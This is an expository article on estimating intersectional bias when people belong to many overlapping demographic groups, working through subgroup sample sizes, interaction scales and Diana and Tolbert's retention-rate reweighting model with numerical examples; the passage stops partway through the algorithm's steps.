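# Estimating intersectional bias when people belong to many overlapping groups

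## How overlapping groups multiply the bias to be estimated

Intersectional bias is unequal treatment that depends on the combination of demographic groups a person belongs to, rather than on any one of them. An employer may select women and men at the same rate, and Black and white applicants at the same rate, yet reject Black women far more often than Black men or white women. Estimating intersectional bias means measuring how a decision process, such as a hiring test, a loan model or a medical referral, treats people in each combination of groups.

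A *group* is everyone who shares one value of one attribute, such as women or people over 60. A *subgroup* is everyone who shares a combination of values, such as Black women over 60. Groups overlap, so a 65-year-old Black woman belongs to at least three of them. A *marginal rate* is the rate for one group, ignoring all other attributes.

Marginal rates are easy to measure because most groups are large. Subgroups are numerous and mostly small, and datasets of ordinary size contain too few people from many of them to measure their rates. Researchers therefore rely on assumptions about how people are distributed over the groups, how the biases against different groups combine, or how alike related subgroups are.

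### Counting the subgroups

Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of possible combinations, so k attributes give 2^k. Diana and Tolbert (2024) begin their model of biased data from this count in *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification*. An auditor may also want to leave an attribute unspecified, for example to look at Black women of any age. Each attribute then has three settings (yes, no or unspecified), and the count rises to 3^k, as Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*. Their Twitter data recorded four yes-or-no attributes of each author (gender, age, location and race), which gives 81 subgroups, or 80 without the one that contains everybody.

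| Yes-or-no attributes (k) | Single groups (2k) | Full combinations (2^k) | Combinations with attributes left open (3^k) | Average records per full combination, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 81 | 625 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 3,486,784,401 | 0.01 |

The lower rows are plausible. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, say that the law typically forbids discrimination on 10 to 20 attributes. The number of subgroups also grows quickly when attributes have more than two values. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, a three-valued gender attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. These combine into 2,592 subgroups,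 even without including age.

### What small subgroups do to the margin of error

Suppose an employer has records of 10,000 applicants and wants to know what share of each subgroup it selected. The standard error of a share p measured on n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. For a selection rate of 50%, the margin is about ±1 percentage point for all 10,000 applicants and ±1.4 points for a group containing half of them. If the records are spread evenly over 1,024 subgroups, each subgroup has about ten people and a margin of ±31 points, so a measured rate of 50% is consistent with true rates from 19% to 81%. The difference between two such subgroups has a margin of ±44 points, since both rates are uncertain. The employer would need about 385 records in each subgroup, or about 394,000 in all, to reduce every subgroup's margin to ±5 points.

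Even an unbiased process would produce alarming figures from data this thin. If every applicant has a 50% chance of success and each of the 1,024 subgroups contains exactly ten people, chance alone will produce, on average, one subgroup in which nobody succeeds and ten in which only one person does. An auditor who looked for the worst-treated subgroup would therefore almost always find one that appeared to face severe bias.

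The formula for the standard error also fails at this size. If the employer rejects all ten members of a subgroup, p is 0 and the formula gives a margin of zero, wrongly implying that the true selection rate must be zero. An exact calculation allows a true rate of up to 31%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that intervals from resampling the data (the bootstrap) are also unreliable in extremely small samples. Himmelreich and colleagues note that when a subgroup has only one member, a classifier's accuracy can only be 0 or 1.

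When people are spread unevenly across subgroups, some subgroups are smaller than an even spread would make them. If ten groups each contain a tenth of the population, and membership in each is independent of membership in the others, then about 3,490 of 10,000 people belong to none of the groups. About 390 belong to one particular group and no other, 43 to a particular pair and no other, and five to a particular trio and no other. Each further membership divides the number by nine, so there is least data on the people who belong to the most minority groups. More familiar attributes show the same pattern in a milder form. In *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) simulated a health survey of 33,000 people, modelled loosely on a real American one, and divided them by sex, race, education, income and age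 into 384 subgroups. The average subgroup held 86 people, but 37 of the subgroups held fewer than ten.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the term "resolution limit" for the point at which statistical uncertainty exceeds the disparity being measured. It warns that the problem affects training as well as auditing, because a model that penalises every observed disparity will lose accuracy to "fix" differences that are only noise. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) rejects the shortcut of treating each combination of attributes as a new attribute and applying single-attribute methods, because the number of new attributes grows exponentially and each has too few samples.

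### Why one person's record is not enough

An auditor has to estimate bias for groups rather than individuals, because one person's outcome does not show whether bias caused it. A rejection looks the same whether the employer was prejudiced or the applicant was unqualified. The auditor therefore estimates a *bias parameter*, a number (usually written β) that measures how strongly a process disadvantages members of a group. This is done by comparing the outcomes of many group members with the outcomes of people outside the group.

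Overlap spoils this comparison. If each group a person belongs to multiplies the person's chances by its own factor, then two women with different ages, races and disabilities have different total factors, and their outcomes are not repeated measurements of one quantity. In an early version of their work, Diana and Tolbert could not bound the error of the estimates in a straightforward way because so many people had their own bias multiplier.

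Subgroups also have to be defined before anyone looks at the outcomes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, observe that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Only a perfect classifier could therefore treat every conceivable subset equally, so it makes sense to require equal treatment only for subsets defined by attributes such as race, sex and age.

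### Equal groups, unequal combinations

Small subgroups are a problem because the marginal rates don't determine the subgroup rates, so the subgroup rates have to be measured. Kearns and colleagues show this with a small example. Half of a population is Black and half white, half are men and half women, and the four combinations are equally common. A classifier selects all Black men and all white women, and nobody else.

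| Selection rate | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Black and white together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each race and each sex has a success rate of 50%, so audits by race and by sex both pass, yet no Black woman or white man can succeed. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*. The example is extreme, but they also found such violations when they trained standard machine-learning models on real data.

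The marginal rates do not determine the subgroup rates. The table has four inner cells, and the overall rate, the rate for women and the rate for Black people place three constraints on them, which leaves one number free. With k yes-or-no attributes there are 2^k subgroup rates, but the overall rate and the k marginal rates supply only k + 1 constraints. For ten attributes, that is 11 constraints on 1,024 unknowns, which leaves 1,013 numbers that only subgroup data or an assumption can supply.

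Researchers were slow to study more than one attribute. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, reviewed 26 widely cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms. Sixteen of the algorithms could handle attributes with more than two values, and only seven of the papers reported results on more than one attribute.

### Crenshaw's argument

The idea that single-attribute audits miss people came from law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) examined how American courts handled discrimination claims by Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors* (1976), five Black women argued that a seniority system perpetuated past discrimination. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a seniority-based layoff. The court found no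 sex discrimination because General Motors had hired white women before 1964. It referred the race claim to another lawsuit and refused to consider race and sex together. It feared that protecting Black women as such would create new protected classes governed only by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

Crenshaw also described what is in effect a small-sample problem. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a court would not let a Black woman represent all women or all Black employees, so she could not use the company's overall figures on sex or race and had only the figures for Black women. The court reasoned that two more promotions would have brought Black women to their expected share of supervisors, and it found no case to answer. There were too few Black women for any disparity to count as significant, as is true of most subgroups in a modern audit.

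Crenshaw concluded that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Later scholars have read this idea in at least two ways, a distinction Diana and Tolbert take from the philosopher Tommy Curry. On the *additive* reading, a person with several disadvantaged identities suffers the sum of the discrimination attached to each. On the *interactive* reading, the identities affect one another, so a Black woman faces discrimination that can't be reconstructed by combining the experiences of Black men and white women. Crenshaw's phrase fits the interactive reading better, but Diana and Tolbert place their own model closer to the additive one.

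In statistics, an *interaction* is narrower than intersectionality. It is the part of a subgroup's outcome that the separate effects of its groups do not predict. Evans and colleagues warn against treating a test for interaction as a test of intersectionality. Black women may face a form of discrimination aimed only at them even when a regression on a particular health outcome shows no interaction. *Understanding unequal ageing* likewise treats intersectionality as a framework for understanding difference and power, which the absence of an interaction cannot refute.

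### "No interaction" depends on the scale

Whether two effects interact depends on what we mean by combining them. Suppose an employer selects 40% of applicants in the reference subgroup, who are under 60 and have no disability. It selects 20% of applicants over 60 with no disability and 30% of disabled applicants under 60. If the two biases simply combine, what selection rate should we expect for disabled applicants over 60?

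One way to calculate the expected rate is to add the effects. Age lowers the selection rate by 20 percentage points and disability lowers it by 10, so the expected rate is 40 − 20 − 10 = 10%. Another way is to multiply them. Age halves the chance of selection and disability cuts it to three quarters, so the expected rate is 40% × 0.5 × 0.75 = 15%. If the true rate is 12%, these applicants do better than the additive estimate and worse than the multiplicative one. From the same data, an analyst who adds would report that the two disadvantages partly offset each other, while one who multiplies would report that they compound.

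The rate is p₀₀ in the reference subgroup, p₁₀ and p₀₁ for people in only one of the two groups, and p₁₁ in the overlap. The additive interaction is p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, which is 0 when effects add. The multiplicative interaction is p₁₁p₀₀ / (p₁₀p₀₁), which is 1 when effects multiply. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, compute both for a study of lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The additive interaction is strongly positive, at about 3 percentage points, but the multiplicative interaction is negative because its value, 0.78, is below 1.

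If both groups affect the outcome, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. With no interaction on either scale, p₁₁ would equal p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₀₀ and p₁₁p₀₀ would equal p₁₀p₀₁. Substituting the first equation into the second gives (p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀) = 0, so at least one group would have no effect. VanderWeele and Knol therefore consider it uninteresting to say only that an interaction exists.

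The result of multiplication also depends on which outcome one counts. The rejection rates in the hiring example are 60%, 80% and 70%. Multiplying the effects on rejection gives 60% × (80/60) × (70/60) = 93.3%, or a selection rate of 6.7%, instead of the 15% from multiplying the effects on selection. Multiplying odds, as logistic regression does, gives a selection rate of about 13.8% whichever outcome one counts. Addition also gives the same result either way, but it can predict impossible rates. If the two single-group selection rates had been 20% and 15%, the prediction for the overlap would have been −5%.

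VanderWeele and Knol recommend checking both the additive and multiplicative scales, and they give a practical reason not to neglect the additive one. Suppose a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, so there is no multiplicative interaction, but treating a hundred patients cures three extra people in the first group and six in the second. Differences can be converted into numbers of people, which employers and regulators usually have to account for, while ratios often give a simpler model of how people are eliminated over successive stages of selection.

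### Two assumptions that share the word "independent"

Much of the literature uses "independent" for two different properties of attributes. *Independent membership* is a property of the population, and means that belonging to one group doesn't change the probability of belonging to another. For two groups A and B, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), so if half of the applicants are women and a tenth are disabled, a twentieth are disabled women. *Separate effects* is a property of the bias, and means that the bias against a combination of groups follows from the biases against each group, on a stated scale, with nothing added by the combination itself.

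In the example from Kearns and colleagues, race and sex are independent of each other, but their effects on the classifier's decisions are not separate. Neither attribute has any effect on average, so if the effects were separate, every subgroup would have a positive rate of 50%. Instead, some subgroups have a rate of 0% and others 100%. Molina and Loiseau make the general point that a classifier can combine attributes even when they are unrelated, because the features it uses may contain information about both.

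The reverse case is just as easy to build. Keep the hiring rates from above, let the effects multiply exactly, and let age and disability go together in a pool of 1,000 applicants:

| Applicants | Number | Selection rate | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60, not disabled | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| Over 60, not disabled | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Under 60, disabled | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Over 60, disabled | 400 | 15% | 60 |

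Of 1,000 applicants, half are over 60 and half are disabled. If age and disability were independent, 250 people would be in both groups, but 400 are. The effects of age and disability on selection are still separate, because being over 60 halves the chance of selection whether or not an applicant is disabled.

This pool also shows why estimators so often rely on both assumptions. An auditor with only marginal rates would find that the employer selected 16% of the over-60s and 38% of younger applicants, a ratio of 0.42, while the true effect of age is 0.5. For disability, the marginal rates are 18% and 36%, a ratio of 0.5, while the true effect is 0.75. Each group's marginal rate reflects part of the bias against the other because the two groups share so many members. With 250 applicants in every row, membership would be independent and the ratios would be exactly 0.5 and 0.75. Independent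 membership thus lets an auditor read separate effects off the marginal rates, provided the effects are separate to begin with.

Authors easily confuse independent effects with independent membership. *How Can Quantitative Analysis Be Used to Improve Occupational Health* describes additive regression as treating sociodemographic variables as "completely independent from one another", but such a regression assumes only that their effects add, and the variables can still be correlated. When Bauer, Churchill and colleagues (2021) write in *Intersectionality in quantitative research* that social positions "are not independent", they mean that the positions shape experience jointly, regardless of how many people hold both. Diana and Tolbert first assumed only that the bias parameters were independent, and later assumed that membership was independent as well.

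Checking the two assumptions requires different data. One can test independent membership by counting the people in each group and in the overlap, without knowing who was selected. Some pairs of attributes clearly fail this test, and Diana and Tolbert name race and zip code as a pair that would not suit their model. Testing separate effects requires outcomes for people in the overlap, and those records are the scarcest.

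## A model with one retention rate per group

Diana and Tolbert's model estimates how severely a dataset underrepresents each of several overlapping groups. It assumes that membership in one group is independent of membership in the others, and that each group has a separate effect on underrepresentation. With these assumptions, the model needs only one number per group and one for the whole population, instead of one for every subgroup.

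A *positive example* is a record of someone with the favourable label, such as a qualified applicant, and a *negative example* is a record of someone without it. Diana and Tolbert assume that every negative example reaches the dataset, while positive examples go missing at unknown rates that depend on a person's groups. A group's *retention rate* is the probability that a positive example from it reaches the dataset. This rate is the bias parameter β, so a lower β means more severe bias. A classifier trained on the remaining records will underestimate how often members of the affected groups are qualified.

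An auditor cannot tell from the biased data alone whether a group lost half its positives or had fewer to begin with. Diana and Tolbert therefore assume that the auditor also has a small unbiased sample from the same population. Their example is the City University of New York, which once had an open-admissions policy. Records from such a period would include students whom a selective university would have rejected.

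### Blum and Stangl's two groups

Diana and Tolbert took the idea of missing positives from Blum and Stangl's *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019). That model has an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B, and nobody belongs to both. The groups have the same *base rate*, or true share of positives. Even the best possible classifier is wrong about a fraction η of each group, because the recorded features do not fully determine the label. The data on group A are accurate, but each positive example from group B remains in the dataset only with probability β, independently of the others.

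This loss can make a classifier reject everyone in group B. Among the people in group B whom the best classifier would accept, a share 1 − η are truly positive. After the loss, (1 − η)β positives remain for every η negatives. If η and β are both one third, that is 2/9 against 3/9, so most of the remaining people are negative, and rejecting them all minimises errors on the biased data.

One remedy is to train the classifier under a constraint called *equal opportunity*, which requires it to accept the same share of the truly positive people in each group. Positives go missing at random within group B, so the share that a classifier accepts does not change, and the best classifier still satisfies the constraint on the biased data. A classifier that rejected everyone in group B would have to reject everyone in group A as well, and would make many errors there. If group B is a fraction r of the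 population, Blum and Stangl prove that the constraint recovers the best classifier whenever

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

When η and β are both one third, this holds as long as group B is less than three quarters of the population. *Demographic parity*, a different constraint that requires equal acceptance rates in the two groups, fails here. If half of group B is positive and half of those positives disappear, only a third of group B's remaining records are positive, so even a perfect classifier would violate parity on the biased data.

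In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extended the result to labels whose error rate varies from person to person, up to a fixed limit, and to arbitrary data if the classifier may leave a small fraction of cases undecided. Their groups still come from a single yes-or-no attribute.

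The other remedy is to reweight the data, counting each error on a surviving positive from group B 1/β times. This requires a value for β, which Blum and Stangl infer by comparing the two groups and assuming they have equal base rates. Suppose half of group A is positive but only a third of the remaining records from group B are. Group A has one positive for every negative, while group B has one for every two, so under this assumption half of group B's positives are missing and β is 0.5. Without the assumption, β can't be inferred this way, because the data would look the same if a third of group B had been positive from the start and none had gone missing. Blum and Stangl concede that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend the assumption with the example of crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but for which police arrest them at very different rates.

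### What Diana and Tolbert change

Diana and Tolbert keep the assumption of missing positives and the reweighting, but let groups overlap and have different base rates. An auditor compares each group in the biased data with the same group in the small unbiased sample, rather than with group A, so a real difference between groups no longer looks like bias.

Estimating β this way requires an unbiased sample with correct labels and enough members of every group. An organisation whose past records are all biased may have no such sample. Blum and Stangl's first remedy, equal opportunity, requires no estimate of β, so it works without measuring the bias.

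Diana and Tolbert's model also covers fewer kinds of bias than Blum and Stangl's, in which positives from group B can be mislabelled, as when a prejudiced manager has scored good résumés as bad, and negatives can also go missing. Blum and Stangl show that reweighting can fail when these happen together. Suppose a quarter of a group is positive, half of those positives are labelled negative, and two thirds of the true negatives disappear. A quarter of the remaining records are still labelled positive, so comparing positive rates reveals no bias. Diana and Tolbert rule this case out by assuming that labels are correct and that no negatives are missing.

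When groups overlap, whether a person's record survives can depend on several groups at once. Diana and Tolbert tried two ways of handling this problem.

### The abandoned regression

In an appendix, Diana and Tolbert describe their first attempt, in which each group had its own multiplier, independent of the others, and group membership could follow any pattern. The probability that a positive example stays in the data is the product of the multipliers of all the person's groups. A positive example from a person in no group is always kept. If being a woman, being over 60 and being disabled have multipliers of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the record of a qualified disabled woman over 60 stays in the data with probability 0.2.

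With k groups there are only k multipliers, but up to 2^k different products, so averaging over a group's members does not reveal its multiplier. Taking logarithms seems to help, because it turns the product into a sum:

log P(survives) = x₁ log b₁ + x₂ log b₂ + … + xₖ log bₖ,

where xᵢ is 1 for members of group i and 0 for everyone else. This looks like a linear regression in which the unknown coefficients are the logarithms of the multipliers. Statisticians have standard formulas for the error of such coefficients, and Diana and Tolbert hoped to use them.

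They ran into three obstacles:

- **There was no clear outcome variable.** The left side of the equation is the logarithm of a probability, which nobody observes. A single record either survives or does not, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. Diana and Tolbert write that the nature of the outcome values "remained unclear".
- **The observations depended on one another.** The standard formulas require independent observations, but all the outcome values would have come from one dataset. If they were the survival rates of groups, for instance, the rate for women and the rate for people over 60 would share many of the same people.
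- **The noise was uneven.** The standard formulas also assume that random error does not depend on the predictors. Here the error comes from sampling, so it varies with a person's groups and with the size of those groups.

In a regression on the logarithms of subgroup survival rates, the estimates for small subgroups can be much noisier than those for large ones. The standard error of the logarithm of a survival rate r, measured on n positives, is roughly √((1 − r)/(nr)). For a subgroup with 1,000 positives and a survival rate of 50%, it is about 0.03, so the estimated rate is typically off by about 3%. For a subgroup with ten positives and a survival rate of 12.5%, it is about 0.84, so the estimate is typically off by a factor of more than two. There is also a 26% chance that none of those ten positives survives, which would leave the auditor with an estimated rate of zero, and zero has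 no logarithm.

### Could another regression have worked?

All three obstacles come from using ordinary linear regression. Statisticians have other regressions for yes-or-no outcomes, and two of them fit this problem.

If the auditor can see which positives went missing, the outcome is whether each positive example survived. *Log-binomial regression* models the logarithm of the probability of a yes-or-no outcome as a sum of effects, which is the equation above. Mittinty and Lynch (2022) explain the method in *Risk Ratio regression*. It chooses the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most likely, so it never takes the logarithm of an outcome. It also allows for uneven noise, because the probability of a yes-or-no outcome determines its variance. The observations are independent if each record survives or disappears independently, as in Blum and Stangl's model.

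The fitting equations for log-binomial regression divide by one minus the fitted probability, so they break down when that probability approaches 1. In a study of whether 1,629 adults quit smoking, Mittinty and Lynch found that the standard procedure reached no answer until they supplied starting values. In Diana and Tolbert's first model, people in no group survive with probability exactly 1, but the auditor can leave them out because their rate is already known. Fitting may still fail because of members of groups with little bias, whose survival probability is close to 1.

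A common alternative is to fit the same equation as if the outcome were a count following a Poisson distribution, then correct the standard errors. *An Alternative Perspective on the Robust Poisson Method* (2021) reports that this method is less prone to such failures in simulations. Mittinty and Lynch warn that the method's fitted probabilities can exceed 1 and that its corrected standard errors tend to be too small in small samples.

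Usually, though, the auditor cannot see the missing records and has only the two datasets. The auditor can then combine them and use each record's source as the outcome, coded 1 for the biased data and 0 for the unbiased sample. Survey statisticians use this method to correct samples of volunteers. In *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples*, Beresovsky, Gershunskaya and Savitsky (2023) prove that if a person enters one sample with probability π₁ and independently enters the other with probability π₀, a record in the combined file comes from the first sample with probability π₁/(π₁ + π₀), so the odds are π₁/π₀.

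Applying this to missing positives gives the regression that Diana and Tolbert were looking for. Everyone has the same chance π₀ of entering the unbiased sample. Let s be the chance that a negative example enters the biased data. A positive example then enters with probability s times the product of the person's multipliers. The log-odds that a record comes from the biased data are

- log(s/π₀) for a negative example, and
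- log(s/π₀) + x₁ log b₁ + … + xₖ log bₖ for a positive example.

This is an ordinary logistic regression. The negatives determine the intercept, and each group has one coefficient that applies only to positives. Each coefficient is the logarithm of that group's multiplier. The derivation requires the effects of the groups to multiply, but it doesn't require group memberships to be independent. The analyst needs enough positives from each group in both samples, but not from each subgroup.

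*Adjusted Logistic Propensity Weighting Methods for Population Inference* (Wang, Valliant and Li, 2020) supports the same approach. It combines a sample of volunteers with the population they came from and shows that the odds of a record coming from the volunteers equal the participation rate. A logistic regression that predicts a record's source is therefore a log-link model of participation. The paper assumes that participation does not depend on the outcome of interest, given the recorded characteristics. Survival in the biased data does depend on the label, so the predictors must include the label, as they do above. *Comparing two samples by penalized logistic regression* (2008) describes the general form, the *density ratio model*, in which the log of the ratio of two samples' densities is a sum of effects.

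Observations may be dependent because the same person can appear in both datasets, but the auditor doesn't need to find the people who appear twice. Beresovsky and colleagues show that the source labels are nearly independent given the predictors, even if one sample is a subset of the other.

A regression could therefore have avoided all three obstacles without restricting group membership. But it would not have given Diana and Tolbert the guarantee they wanted, which was a proof that a stated number of records keeps the error below a stated limit with high probability. The standard errors of these regressions are approximations that become accurate as samples grow. For an auditor who mainly wants estimates and reasonable margins of error, the two-sample regression looks like the better choice, because groups in real data are often correlated.

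### Three assumptions about membership

Diana and Tolbert instead changed the model. Their final version redefines βᵢ, previously a multiplier for group i alone, as the share of all positive examples in group i that survive, whatever other groups those people belong to. The overall retention rate, β₀, is the share of all positive examples that survive.

Like any marginal rate, βᵢ includes some of the bias against other groups. To separate these influences, Diana and Tolbert assume independent membership in three populations:

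1. everyone,
2. people with a positive label, and
3. the positives that remain in the biased data.

The assumptions must hold for every set of groups, not just for pairs. They are also separate requirements, because two attributes can be independent in a population but correlated among its positive members. If a university admits only people who are athletes or musicians, the two talents will be negatively correlated among its students even if they are independent in the population.

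Given the second assumption, the third is equivalent to assuming that each group multiplies the chance of survival by its own factor. If membership is independent among positives and each group acts in this way, membership remains independent among the survivors. Conversely, if membership is independent both before and after the loss, the chance of survival must be a product of separate factors.

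### Deriving the three lemmas

Results 2.1 to 2.3 in Diana and Tolbert connect the groups to their overlaps. In all three, I is a set of groups, |I| is the number of groups in it, and pᵢ is the true share of positives in group i.

**Lemma 2.1** gives the share of positives in an overlap. By Bayes' rule,

P(positive | in all groups of I) = P(positive) × P(in all groups of I | positive) / P(in all groups of I).

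The first two assumptions allow both membership probabilities to be split into products, one factor for each group. The right side becomes P(positive) multiplied, for each group, by P(in group i | positive) / P(in group i). By Bayes' rule again, each of these ratios equals pᵢ / P(positive). Collecting the powers of P(positive) gives

P(positive | in all groups of I) = P(positive)^(1−|I|) × ∏ pᵢ.

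The auditor multiplies the overall rate by the ratio of each group's rate to the overall rate. If 50% of everyone is positive, but only 30% of group A and 30% of group B are, the lemma gives a rate of 50% × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18% for people in both groups.

This is a strong claim about the world because it rules out any interaction in the true positive rates. It can also produce impossible values. If 50% of everyone is positive but 80% of group A and 80% of group B are, the lemma gives 128% for the overlap, so the first two assumptions cannot both hold there. The assumptions have an odd consequence even when the values are possible. If groups A and B both have below-average positive rates, their members are more common among negatives than among positives. Mixing positives and negatives would then produce a positive correlation between A and B in the whole population, unless a negative correlation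 among the negatives happened to cancel it exactly.

**Lemma 2.2** gives a group's retention rate from its positive rates in the two datasets. Imagine N people in group i. Of these, Npᵢ are positive and N(1 − pᵢ) are negative. After the loss, Npᵢβᵢ positives remain, together with all the negatives. If pᵦᵢ is the share of positives in group i of the biased data, then

pᵦᵢ = pᵢβᵢ / (pᵢβᵢ + 1 − pᵢ).

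Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting the terms that contain βᵢ gives pᵢβᵢ(1 − pᵦᵢ) = pᵦᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and therefore

1/βᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵦᵢ) / (pᵦᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

The formula divides a group's odds of being positive in the biased data by its odds in the unbiased sample. If a group has one positive for every negative in the unbiased sample, but three positives for every eight negatives in the biased data, its retention rate is 3/8. The same calculation on all the records gives β₀. Sharma and Deshpande derive a matching formula for individuals, in which a person in the disadvantaged group whose probability of being positive is η in the original data has a probability of βη/(1 − η + βη) in the biased data.

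An earlier version of the paper, from 2023, took the positive rate in the biased data to be pᵢβᵢ. This is wrong because losing positives also makes the group smaller. In the example above, this formula gives a positive rate of 18.75%, while the actual rate is 3/11, or 27.3%. The 2023 version also set the positive rate of an overlap equal to the product of the groups' rates. If half of everyone is positive and group membership is independent of the label, the product gives 25% for the overlap of two groups instead of 50%. Lemmas 2.1 and 2.2 correct both mistakes.

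The formula in Lemma 2.2 correctly gives each group's average retention rate however the groups overlap, provided that no negatives are missing and both datasets come from the same population. If negatives also go missing, the formula gives the retention rate of positives divided by that of negatives. The derivation never uses independent membership, although Diana and Tolbert write in their appendix that independence makes the groups' rates possible to estimate. Independence matters only when the auditor combines those rates.

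**Lemma 2.3** does the combining. The derivation is the same as for Lemma 2.1, except that it considers only positive examples and "survives" takes the place of "positive". By Bayes' rule,

P(survives | positive, in all groups of I) = β₀ × P(in all groups of I | survives, positive) / P(in all groups of I | positive).

The second and third assumptions split the two membership probabilities into products. The ratio for each group equals βᵢ/β₀, which gives

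P(survives | positive, in all groups of I) = β₀^(1−|I|) × ∏ βᵢ.

For two groups a and b, this is βₐβᵦ/β₀. Dividing by β₀ is necessary because each group's retention rate already reflects the average bias against the other group, so a plain product would count that bias twice.

With these lemmas, the auditor of ten overlapping groups needs eleven retention rates instead of 1,024, and can estimate each from a whole group or the whole population.

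### An example with two groups

Suppose there are 1,600 positive examples and 1,600 negative ones. Groups A and B each contain half of the positives and half of the negatives, and membership in A is independent of membership in B. Belonging to A halves a positive example's chance of survival, and so does belonging to B.

| People | Positives before the loss | Positives after the loss | Retention rate | Negatives |
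|---|---|---|---|---|
| In neither group | 400 | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| In A only | 400 | 200 | 50% | 400 |
| In B only | 400 | 200 | 50% | 400 |
| In both groups | 400 | 100 | 25% | 400 |
| Everyone | 1,600 | 900 | 56.25% | 1,600 |

The auditor sees only positive rates. In the unbiased sample, about half of every group is positive. In the biased data, group A has 300 positives and 800 negatives, a positive rate of 27.3%. Lemma 2.2 gives a retention rate of 300/800, or 0.375, for group A and the same for group B. Overall, the biased data contain 900 positives and 1,600 negatives, so β₀ is 0.5625.

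Belonging to A halves the chance of survival, but group A's retention rate is 0.375 rather than 0.5 because half of its members also belong to B. Lemma 2.3 gives the correct retention rate for the overlap, 0.375 × 0.375 / 0.5625 = 0.25. Multiplying the two rates without dividing by β₀ would give 0.14.

Lemma 2.3 describes people who belong to *at least* the groups in the set. For the set containing only A, it gives 0.375, the average for everyone in A, rather than the 0.5 for people in A but not B. To get the rate for an exact combination, an auditor has to treat "not in B" as a group too. The retention rate for people not in B is 600/800, or 0.75, so the formula gives 0.375 × 0.75 / 0.5625 = 0.5 for people in A but not B. For people in neither group, it gives 0.75 × 0.75 / 0.5625 = 1. This is valid because if A is independent of B, it is also independent of not being in B.

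### When the overlap formula fails

The formula for the overlap can be wrong if membership is correlated or if the effects are not separate. The table compares the example above with one case of each. All three start with 1,600 positives, half of them in A and half in B.

| Case | Positives before the loss (neither, A only, B only, both) | Positives after the loss | Retention rate of A and of B | β₀ | Overlap rate from Lemma 2.3 | True overlap rate |
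|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent groups, each halves survival | 400, 400, 400, 400 | 400, 200, 200, 100 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Correlated groups, each halves survival | 640, 160, 160, 640 | 640, 80, 80, 160 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Independent groups, only the overlap loses positives | 400, 400, 400, 400 | 400, 400, 400, 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0 |

The formula exaggerates the bias when the groups are correlated. Most members of A also belong to B, so A's retention rate reflects nearly the full bias against both groups, and so does B's. Combining the two rates therefore counts much of the same loss twice. An auditor who used the result to reweight the data would give each surviving positive in the overlap a weight of 6.7 instead of 4.

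The two-sample regression gets this case right. Suppose the unbiased sample contains a tenth of the original population. For people in neither group, the biased data contain 640 positives and the unbiased sample 64, a ratio of 10, the same as for negatives. The ratio for positives is 80 to 16, or 5, for people in A only, and 160 to 64, or 2.5, for people in both groups. Each membership halves the ratio, so the regression estimates a multiplier of 0.5 for each group and 0.25 for the overlap.

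In the last case, the bias falls only on people who belong to both groups, as when General Motors did not hire Black women before 1964. The formula spreads the loss over everyone in A and everyone in B, so it estimates that a third of the positives in the overlap survive, when none do. The regression would also miss this unless the analyst added a separate term for the overlap. Reweighting cannot help because there are no surviving records to reweight.

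The auditor can detect both failures in the biased data, because the third assumption concerns only the surviving positives. In the correlated case, 960 positives survive, and a quarter of them belong to each group. Independence would put 60 in the overlap, but there are 160. In the last case, 1,200 survive and a third belong to each group, so independence would put 133 in the overlap, but there are none. This check is easy for pairs of large groups, but with three or four small groups, the expected number of survivors in the overlap may be less than one, so an empty overlap is no evidence for or against independence.

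## What the retention-rate model needs and how it performed

With the retention rates, an auditor can reweight a biased dataset to make up for the missing records. Diana and Tolbert built an algorithm on this idea, derived a bound on how much data it needs, and tested the algorithm on three public datasets. The bound grows extremely fast with the number of groups, and two of the algorithm's formulas are wrong. In the experiments, models trained with the method were still nearly as accurate as models trained on complete data.

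### The reweighting algorithm

The algorithm takes a small unbiased sample and a large biased dataset. It has four steps:

1. Compute the share of positives in the unbiased sample, overall and in each group.
2. Compute the same shares in the biased data.
3. Convert each pair of shares into a retention rate.
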